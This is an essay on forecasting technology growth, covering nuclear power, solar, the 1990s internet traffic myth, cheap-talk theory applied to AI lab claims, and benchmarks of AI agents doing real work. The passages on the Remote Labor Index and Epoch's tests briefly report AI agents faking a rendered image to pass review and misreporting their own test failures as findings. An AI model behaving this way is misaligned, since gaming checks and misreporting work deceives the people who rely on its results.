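US utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In the middle of this boom, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast 825–1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 Energy Information Administration article by Gielecki and Hewlett. Capacity had reached 99 GW by 1994 and has stayed near that level since, so even the low end of the forecast is at least 26 years early.

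Later forecasts were lower but still too high. In 1979 the congressional auditor GAO reported that the government's expectations just before the Three Mile Island accident implied 340 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. GAO also calculated that there would be 152 GW if regulators issued no more construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had one. Even that was about one and a half times what the country ended up with, because utilities abandoned many reactors they had permission to build.

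The accident can't explain why orders stopped, since utilities had already placed the last one in 1978 and completed none of those they ordered after 1973. Orders stopped partly because growth in electricity demand slowed, from 8.3% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 2.9% a year over the next two decades. A planner who extended the earlier rate from 1972 to 2000 would have forecast about four times as much demand as the later rate produces. If the AEC's planners did something similar, the slowdown accounts for at least half of their error in proportional terms.

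Construction costs were the other large problem. Gielecki and Hewlett reported the average cost of 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and without interest:

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 0.48 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 0.34 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 0.29 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 0.31 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 0.26 |
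| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 0.37 |

Utilities raised their cost estimates for each new group of plants, but final costs rose even faster until the last group. Companies had moved to large reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and they designed most plants individually. Construction took so long that the lessons of one plant came too late for the next. New safety rules forced expensive changes to plants that were half built. A solar manufacturer, by contrast, makes millions of nearly identical panels and can change the process within months.

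### What cost data would have shown

In 1972, most of the plants were unfinished, so a forecaster didn't have the final costs in that table. But the initial estimates, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 36% in four years. For the plants begun in 1966–67, utilities had nearly doubled their estimates by the time construction was three quarters complete. Each utility knew its own figures, but the government didn't publish this analysis until 1986, so an outsider would have had to ask the utilities.

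| | US nuclear power in 1972 | World solar power in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 23 reactors ordered a year | Capacity growing by 38% a year |
| Cost | Opening estimates up 36% in four years | Module prices falling by about 10% a year since 1980 |
| Official forecast | 825–1,500 GW in 2000 | 180 GW in 2024 |
| Outcome | Just under 100 GW | About 2,260 GW |
| Forecast ÷ outcome | 8–15 | 0.08 |

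Way and colleagues make the same comparison. Solar, wind and batteries have recently grown about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s, but their costs have fallen while nuclear costs rose. A forecaster could have used the cost trends, but not the growth rates, to predict which technology would stall.

Solar and nuclear were picked with hindsight, so they can't establish a general rule, and falling costs don't guarantee growth. In the IEA's own counterexample, onshore wind, costs kept falling in 2017, yet the world added only 44 GW that year, down from 65 GW in 2015. Rising costs seem to be a more reliable signal that growth won't last, since it's hard to see how a technology that competes on price could keep spreading for decades while its price goes up.

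### The logistic curve and the unknown ceiling

No technology grows exponentially forever. Forecasters often use the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out exponential and then flattens:

*N*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*N* is the amount in use at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *m* is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Early on, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is close to

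*N*(*t*) ≈ *K*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*)

The ceiling now appears only in combination with *m*. A high ceiling reached late and a low one reached early produce almost the same early data.

Two hypothetical technologies both start at 1 unit with *r* = 0.3. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
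| 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 15 | 48 | 83 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 |

After five years they differ by about 3%, less than the disagreement between published counts of solar installations. The only early sign of the ceiling is a slight fall in the growth rate, which equals *r*(1 − *N* ÷ *K*). In year 10 the growth rate is about 25% for the first technology and 29% for the second. Solar's actual growth ranged from 20% to 72% a year between 1998 and 2010, so a forecaster would have had little chance of noticing a difference of four points.

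Fitting a curve to the data doesn't solve this. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) showed that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. A separate method in the thesis, based on how 120 past technologies spread, gives a median forecast of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year by 2050, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range, from 13 to 470, probably reflects the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to help a planner much.

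The level, the growth rate and the ceiling therefore need separate evidence. Recent sales or installations give the level, and several years of the same series give the growth rate, though that rate may not last. The ceiling depends on things outside the series, such as how many customers could eventually use the product, what it will cost them and what else they could buy. The IEA knew the level of solar installations but got the growth rate wrong, while the AEC's planners had seen rapid growth but were wrong about the ceiling.

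Solar installations may now be levelling off, as nuclear power's did, or only pausing. Jäger-Waldau reports that forecasts for 2026 range from a shrinking market to about 750 GW. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3.6 terawatts of additions between 2026 and 2031, about 600 GW a year if that covers six full years (PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*). Solar's cost data differ from nuclear power's in the 1970s. In 2025 investment in solar fell by 11.5% while installations rose by 15%, so the world spent about 23% less per gigawatt.

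But solar's growth could reach a limit while panels are still getting cheaper. In the IEA's simulations for India, once solar supplies more than about 10% of electricity, extra power at midday is worth less, and after 2030 solar becomes less competitive even though its costs continue to fall. Batteries can move some of that power to the evening, and their prices are falling too. How far solar can grow now depends partly on battery prices, which a forecaster won't find in records of solar installations.

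## Internet traffic in the 1990s: a growth figure that misled an industry

The IEA's solar forecasters at least knew how fast solar power had been growing. In the late 1990s, many telecom companies planned their networks around a growth rate for internet traffic that had been out of date since about 1997. They believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it each year by

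2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.5

Internet traffic was only about doubling each year. The higher figure that misled the industry came from insiders, who had private information but also a financial interest in promoting rapid growth, much like AI developers today.

### How the claim spread

The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days".

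On one page the department credited the figure to UUNET. According to a message from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, quoted in Coluccio (2010), the department took it from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which named UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. On another page the department cited a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power, as TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) noted. The Associated Press then attributed the figure to the government.

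William Kennard, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated the growth figure in a February 2000 speech, which the State Department published in *FCC Chairman Comments on Telecommunications Progress* (International Information Programs, 2000). His predecessor, Reed Hundt, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Most of the people who cited the figure were probably repeating UUNET, though anyone who saw it in all these places might have thought that several people had checked it.

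Companies also used the claim to persuade investors. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* describes a meeting in late 2000 at which James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Crowe offered this as proof that the supply of optical fibre couldn't keep up with demand. If he had been right, Level 3 could have expected very high profits.

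### What the measurements showed

Coffman and Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratory, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, grown about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, and then gone back to doubling each year. UUNET's claim had therefore once been roughly true. The Inktomi paper's data ended in 1996, as the fast growth was ending.

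The table gives later estimates of traffic on US backbones, in terabytes a month, from Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column shows how much traffic there would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
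| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claimed growth rate implied more than 1,000 times as much traffic as there actually was. Since traffic was doubling each year, it would have taken about ten more years to reach that level.

Outsiders could have worked out that the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was wrong. In 1997 about 20 million home accounts were each online for about 25 hours a month, receiving about 5,000 bits a second, for a total of roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko assumed that offices produced at least as much again, which gives a minimum of 2,000 terabytes a month. That is close to their main estimate and about a tenth of what the 100-day claim implied.

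UUNET's commercial figures supported the same conclusion. In early 1998 John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said that its revenue was doubling each year and the bandwidth of its links was growing tenfold. UUNET hadn't cut its prices much, so customers were probably buying about twice as much service each year. A forecaster would have estimated traffic growth much more accurately from the revenue than from the bandwidth.

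### Why the error lasted

Odlyzko later concluded that Sidgmore and O'Dell had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on UUNET's own network. The press and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. Even experts misunderstood each other. Odlyzko (2010) told a mailing list for network engineers that the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic at a 1998 conference, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither noticed.

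Capacity can grow much faster than use. When JANET, Britain's academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, its press release reported afternoon traffic on the new link above 80 of the available 90 megabits a second. But JANET's published statistics show that daily traffic rose by less than a third.

This explanation doesn't excuse everyone at UUNET. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. Around the end of that year, O'Dell himself wrote that traffic was doubling annually.

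In 2010 Odlyzko asked the engineers on the mailing list what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of their replies, people from small or new companies, some of which really were growing at enormous rates, had often taken the claim seriously, while veterans at large providers had known by the late 1990s that it was false. The veterans could see the traffic their networks exchanged with UUNET's, but they didn't publicly dispute the claim. One provider, Genuity, decided that reporting slower growth might make people think it was losing customers.

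The managers of AT&T's internet service had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. When Odlyzko persuaded them in late 2000 that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining on its rivals, but the belief that it was falling behind had helped the managers get money from head office. "Few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions," Odlyzko wrote about a similar myth concerning how full data networks were.

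AI developers' claims can be misread in the same way, as when people took Amodei's 90% figure to mean all code. The engineers' silence also suggests that a lab's claim isn't confirmed just because its competitors don't dispute it, since those competitors may benefit from the same belief.

### The telecom bust

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies increased their miles of long-distance fibre about fivefold. Over the same period, new equipment that sends many colours of light through one fibre raised the potential capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold. Together these changes multiplied total potential capacity by about 500, while demand grew only about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

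Demand grew so little partly because the internet was still a small part of the network. In 1997 it had 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Companies' private data lines had 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls had the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Over four years, these rates give total growth of

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

If internet traffic had grown 12.5-fold each year, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold, and even 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. So anyone who believed the claim had good reason to build more capacity.

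In a remark to *The Economist* quoted by TaoSecurity, Odlyzko estimated that the unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and its former chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, later went to prison for accounting fraud.

Estimates of how much fibre lay unused depend on what one counts:

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
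| The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) | January 2002 | 95% of fibre unused |
| Channel Futures (2001) | December 2001 | 80% of fibre unused |
| Merrill Lynch, in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* | March 2001 | 97% of capacity unused, on average |
| Merrill Lynch's later estimate, also in Lightwave | 2002 | 89% of capacity unused, on average |

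eWeek reported that the consulting firm TeleChoice, working with the major carriers, found instead that 63% of the main routes between large cities were at or near capacity. Both findings can be right if TeleChoice measured mainly the lines in service and the others included unconnected fibre. Companies also tend to lay spare fibre on purpose, because digging the trench costs much more than the fibre itself, so the 95% figure exaggerates the waste.

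Prices are better evidence of a glut. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million to $1.8 million in about two years, up to June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Better equipment explains some of that fall, but probably not all of it.

The internet kept growing while the companies failed. US backbone traffic roughly quadrupled between December 2000 and December 2002. Online shops made 0.64% of American retail sales in the last quarter of 1999, according to the Commerce Department's *Digital Economy 2000* (2000). Their share was about 16% by 2025. Some of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still unused, although companies are now laying more, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

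The optimists were right that the internet would change commerce, but investors who relied on their growth rate could still lose everything. A sceptic who took the bankruptcies as proof that the internet had failed would also have been badly wrong.

### Cheap talk

Anyone could repeat the growth claim at no expense, and its audience had no easy way to check it. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which a speaker who knows a fact describes it to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The more their interests differ, the less information the statement can convey.

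Suppose a company needs between 0 and 100 units of new network capacity, with every amount equally likely. A supplier knows the right amount but always wants the company to build 10 units more than it needs. If the company believed the supplier's exact figures, the supplier would add 10 to each one. The company would learn to subtract 10, the supplier would start adding 20, and soon the company could no longer use exact figures to work out how much it needs.

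A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the supplier says only whether the need is below or above 30, and the company builds the midpoint of that range, either 15 or 65. If the true need is exactly 30, the supplier wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The supplier prefers 15 if the need is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

With a bias of *b* units, the number of different messages that the company can believe is at most the largest whole number *N* for which

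2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 100

| Supplier's bias | Most messages the company can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7 |
| 5 units | 3 |
| 10 units | 2 |
| 25 units or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that talk is useless when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. Crowe's problem was different, because Level 3 benefited if investors expected high demand, whatever the true demand was. He therefore had a reason to make the same claim in either case. If a speaker would make a statement whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of one.

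Speakers can rarely lie without any consequence, though. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and information the listener can verify at the other, with many possibilities in between. The more a speaker would lose by making a false statement, the more a listener can learn from what the speaker says.

### Bias in company forecasts

Earnings forecasts fall in the middle of this range. A company's managers know things that investors don't, but investors can soon check the forecast against audited accounts. Rogers and Stocken studied these forecasts in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002), a working paper later published in *The Accounting Review* (2005).

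They found that managers' bias depended on their motives and on how easily investors could detect it. A forecast is hard to judge if the company's earnings are erratic or if analysts disagree about them. In those conditions, companies in financial trouble were more optimistic than healthy ones. Companies with few competitors were more pessimistic than those with many, which would make sense if they wanted to discourage new rivals.

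Investors corrected for some of this. When managers forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, investors immediately discounted the forecast by about the right amount. They took bad news at face value, although it was also predictably biased, and share prices adjusted only later. Blanes i Vidal (2003) similarly found that investors reacted more to a stock analyst's bad news than to good news, especially if they already suspected the analyst of bias.

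The law also affects what managers say. Since 1995, US law has protected companies from lawsuits over forecasts made in good faith, a protection that opponents called a "license to lie". It doesn't cover initial public offerings or forecasts that a plaintiff can prove the managers knew were false. Rogers and Stocken didn't test companies that were raising capital, because earlier research had found that those companies' forecasts were unbiased, probably for fear of lawsuits.

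The study covered only forecasts that gave a number or a range. Lab timelines are often vaguer and have later deadlines, which makes bias harder to detect. If AI executives behave like the managers in the study, their bias should be largest in timelines like these.

### What AI developers gain and risk

Developers have several reasons to make bold claims. A lab that seems close to a breakthrough can more easily raise money and attract researchers who want to take part. It may also have more influence on governments, including over rules that a large lab could afford to follow and a small one couldn't. Labs that spend more than they earn depend on investors' confidence, as troubled companies do, although the labs aren't failing.

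There are still good reasons to listen to AI developers. Labs test their models before release, so they often know what will be possible a few months before anyone else does. They also need researchers, customers and investors to believe them next year. Stock traders use the term "liar's discount" for the lower share price of a company whose managers have misled analysts before. Bluffing would also be ruinously expensive for a lab with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's.

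These arguments support some kinds of statement much better than others:

| Statement by a lab | Who can check it | Likely cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Past revenue in a share-offering document | Auditors and regulators, before and after publication | Lawsuits, possibly prison |
| A released model's score on a public test | Outside researchers, within weeks | Damaged reputation |
| Next year's revenue, told to investors | Those investors, in about a year | More difficulty raising money |
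| US unemployment in 2030, told to a journalist | Anyone, but only in 2030 | Mostly embarrassment |

Even the accounts in the top row aren't completely reliable, since WorldCom published false ones for several years. But a forecaster should still give more weight to a statement if the lab would lose a lot were it soon shown to be false.

A lab's private information is also limited in scope. UUNET's engineers knew their own network well but could see much less of the rest of the internet. Similarly, a lab knows its unreleased models and its own customers' usage, but not how many people those customers plan to hire. Its private information is therefore much more useful for forecasting capabilities in the short term than for forecasting impact.

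Labs probably attract people who already expect AI to change the world, so their staff could sincerely share that belief, risk their careers on it and still be mistaken.

### Warnings about jobs

Warnings of job losses are unusual because they can harm the companies that make them, both by inviting regulation and by making customers' employees less willing to use the product. When a statement harms the lab that makes it, that is normally a reason to believe it. But a warning can also work as advertising, so it is hard to judge how much it really harms the lab.

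Executives with similar commercial interests can make very different forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has said that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects no effect on the number of jobs, according to Rogelberg. Both companies benefit if businesses spend more on AI. The company in the supplier example could interpret the message because it knew the direction and size of the bias. Nobody knows either for job forecasts, so a forecaster can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

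The softer tone that Altman and Amodei adopted in 2026, before their companies' planned share offerings, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a chief executive who had seen reassuring evidence would soften a warning 80% of the time. One who had seen none might do so 10% of the time in an ordinary year and 50% of the time before a share offering. The likelihood ratio would be 8 in the ordinary year but only 1.6 before the offering. (The percentages are invented.)

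A share offering also gives executives a legal reason to be careful, so the softer forecasts could be more honest than the earlier ones. This argument is stronger for forecasts of a company's own revenue than of national unemployment, because investors would struggle to show that a wrong unemployment forecast had cost them money. Altman's remark about how few entry-level jobs had disappeared is more useful than his tone, because forecasters can check it against employment data.

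## Slow adoption or missing ability: what a small measured effect shows

Employment and productivity figures show little effect of AI so far, and people who accept those figures disagree about why. Some think AI systems can already do a great deal of work but organisations are slow to use them. Others think organisations would quickly use AI systems that could do the work, so the small effect shows that the systems still lack the necessary skills.

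Slow adoption and missing ability support different forecasts. If adoption is slow, much of the effect of today's models is still to come, even if AI stops improving. If the models lack the ability, the effect will stay small until they improve, and then it could quickly become large.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave a detailed account of slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

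1. A new model affects the economy only after companies build products on it and customers learn to use them.
2. Learning to use a product well means changing habits, contracts, rules and the way people divide up work.
3. Organisations make those changes at their own pace, which a better model does little to speed up.
4. Large economic effects will therefore take decades, even if models improve quickly.

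In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account includes some missing ability as well as slow adoption. They stress that a tool can do impressive things and still be too unreliable where mistakes are serious, and they don't claim that the models are already good enough for most jobs. Narayanan's more recent argument, that checking and supervision grow as AI takes over the core of a job, also involves both.

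The strongest objection is that organisations can already bring in new ability quickly by hiring someone. A firm that needs three years to reorganise around new software can fill a vacancy in two months.

### The case for missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, built his explanation on that comparison:

1. Firms take on new workers all the time without redesigning themselves.
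2. An AI as capable as a good employee would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had proved itself.
3. Firms would therefore hire such systems quickly, and AI developers' revenue would start to approach the wages of office workers, which come to tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide.
4. Revenue is far below that, so the systems can't yet do what those workers do.

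In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion, or 0.6% of $20 trillion. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because AI may do a task for a small fraction of the wage it replaces.

Patel thinks the main missing skill is learning on the job. An employee becomes useful over several months by learning from corrections and noticing what a particular boss or client wants, while a model mostly starts each task afresh. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn this way in any white-collar job by 2032. In December 2025 he dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models couldn't do. Epoch AI quoted his remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch thought the results of AI Digest's survey of forecasters largely supported him, with the labs' unexpectedly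 high revenue as a possible counterexample.

Patel's argument shows only that no complete substitute for an employee exists. A system that does 40% of a job could still be worth a great deal, but the firm would have to rearrange the other 60% around it, which is the slow process Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A human hire can also bring something besides ability, such as the radiologist's licence that public insurers require.

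### What each explanation predicts

| Question | If adoption is slow | If ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where do effects appear first? | In firms with few rules and little to reorganise | In the tasks AI does well, at most kinds of firm |
| What happens when a better model arrives? | Use rises slowly | Use jumps once the work is good enough to accept |
| Do new firms outgrow old ones? | Yes, because they can organise around AI from the start | Not by much, because both lack the same skills |
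| How does AI do when nothing prevents its use? | Well | Badly |

The last row is the easiest to check, because a researcher can give an AI a real work task and everything needed to do it, then see whether the result is acceptable.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each project and supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 29 hours and $633.

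An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%, and these were mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total value. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. No manager, regulator or old computer system stood in the agents' way, so slow adoption can't explain these failures, and Patel was right about whole projects in 2025.

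The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the gain as proof that the model can do tasks that AI previously could not.

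Better test conditions account for some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the mid-2026 round had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Firms can buy similar arrangements, so they can still get the improvement.

A score of 15.8% may have been too low to make the agent worth hiring. The centre allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost

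$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

compared with an average of $633 for the professional. At 41.3% and the same budget, the figure falls to about $360. (This leaves out the client's time spent checking, and a client who knew which projects suited the agent would pay less.) A firm that tried AI for this work in mid-2026 and went back to freelancers wasn't necessarily being slow.

Checking AI's work is a serious burden because AI can't yet do it reliably. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model. The center also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. A manager therefore can't use how long a project would take a person to predict whether AI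 will succeed, and has to find out by trial and error.

A similar test gives a comparable result for the best models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 professional tasks with verifiable results, and the top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Opus 5.5 passes 43.4%, about twice its score on the Remote Labor Index, so scores depend heavily on which tasks are chosen.

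The index also leaves out much of what employees do. It covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, and excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Each project is separate, so the index can't show whether an agent would improve over six months in the same job. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. This result weakens the claim that models can't learn from practice, though a board game gives much clearer feedback than office work does.

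### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a set of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. By October, his colleagues had expanded this into a test of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

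In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged AI models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

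*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

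If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in a month, but the number of automated tasks did not increase. Test scores can therefore improve for some time with no economic effect, and an effect can then appear suddenly once the work is acceptable. Epoch has seen this happen once, with a basic chart-making task. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

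Epoch is about as willing to adopt AI as any organization, since its staff study AI and have no regulator to satisfy. When it doesn't give a task to AI, the most likely reason is that the model isn't good enough. A hospital or a bank might have left the chart task with a person for years, so Epoch's speed is weak evidence of how quickly other organizations adopt AI.

### When workers get a better model

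*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment that removed the delay between a model's release and its use. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, each with one of 13 models or none, assigned at random. Having a model raised their pay per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 146%. But newer models added only a little more. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, which would add up to about a third after five years.

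The models' own work improved steadily as developers trained them with more computing power, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. Neither slow adoption nor missing ability predicts this result, because the workers were already using the better models, which were capable of better work. Gains were also much smaller on tasks that required several steps in other software than on analysis and writing ($0.34 a minute against $1.58), though participants had only a chatbot, which makes such tasks harder.

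Privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems were the main barriers to saving more time with a chatbot for the simulated workers in Wan and colleagues' study, apart from limits such as the inability to do physical work. A new employee gets past these barriers with a login and a signed confidentiality agreement, but a model with no access to the files will look incapable even if it could do the work. Slow adoption is therefore a better explanation here than missing ability.

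### Surveys of business adoption

The main official measure of AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes was 3.7% in September 2023, 5.4% in February 2024 and just under 10% in August 2025. Late in 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The share jumped to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates the growth in adoption.

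Before the change, the share of firms using AI had risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, even though developers released much better models during that time. That fits slow adoption, but the survey counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI, so it would not show a jump in use among firms that had already adopted it.

Such jumps do seem to happen. AI revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, and the gain in Claude Code users' output rose sharply after one model release in November 2025. Existing users respond to a better model within weeks, while firms that don't use AI take much longer to start. A forecaster will therefore tend to favour the missing-ability explanation when looking only at revenue, and slow adoption when looking only at the census survey.

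In the bureau's first detailed analysis, published in 2024, the reason firms most often gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. Some were probably right, and others hadn't checked. Young firms were more likely to use AI, which fits the slow-adoption explanation, but young firms also tend to adopt other new technology sooner. Among the programmers He and colleagues studied, AI helped much more in new repositories than in old ones. This may be because old code needs reorganising before AI can help, or because the models are worse at understanding it. A better test would compare the growth of firms founded since 2023 with that of older firms in the same trade.

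Europe's figures are higher. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Denmark had the highest rate in 2024, at about 28%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours there through the end of that year. The fact that most Danish firms weren't using AI can't explain why earnings hadn't changed for the workers who did use chatbots.

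### The age of the models behind a statistic

Employment data for any quarter reflect the models that firms had already put to work, which are older than the ones in the news. Suppose a firm takes six months to test and install a new model, two more to see the results and change its hiring plans, and another two before the change affects who is on the payroll. (These delays are assumptions, and many firms are slower.)

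| Step | Model from November 2025 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| In use at the firm | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| New hiring plan | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Change visible on the payroll | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| First official estimate | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| Best index score at release | 2.5% | 41.3% |

On these assumptions, when the jobs figures for September 2026 were collected, the economy was using agents that could complete 2.5% of freelance projects. By the time most people had read the figures, an agent could complete 40%. If the figures show little change in employment, that is good evidence that the models of late 2025 didn't displace many workers, but almost no evidence about Fable 5.2, because the figures would be the same whatever effect it later has on jobs.

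Rapid progress complicates both explanations. Even if the September figures reflect missing ability in the older models, the current ones may not have the same limits. Slow adoption may also have been sensible, since rapid progress can delay adoption even at a well-run firm. A firm that began testing Opus 4.6 early in 2026 would have finished at about the time Fable 5 arrived with nearly four times the score, and might reasonably have started again.

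Firms also don't always use the best model they can buy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 only for the hardest. He still uses Opus 5.5 for most purposes himself. Much of the AI work in late 2026 therefore came from models that score about half as high on the index as the best one.

The delay should be shortest in freelance work, where a client can send a brief to an AI agent instead of a person without changing anything else in the business. If Fable 5.2's score is a good guide to what clients will accept, spending on human freelancers in the categories the index covers should begin to weaken during 2027, well before any effect on national employment. If it hasn't weakened by the end of that year, the reason is more likely to be that clients need something the index doesn't measure than that institutions are slow to adopt.

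## What the cases share and what larger records of forecasts add

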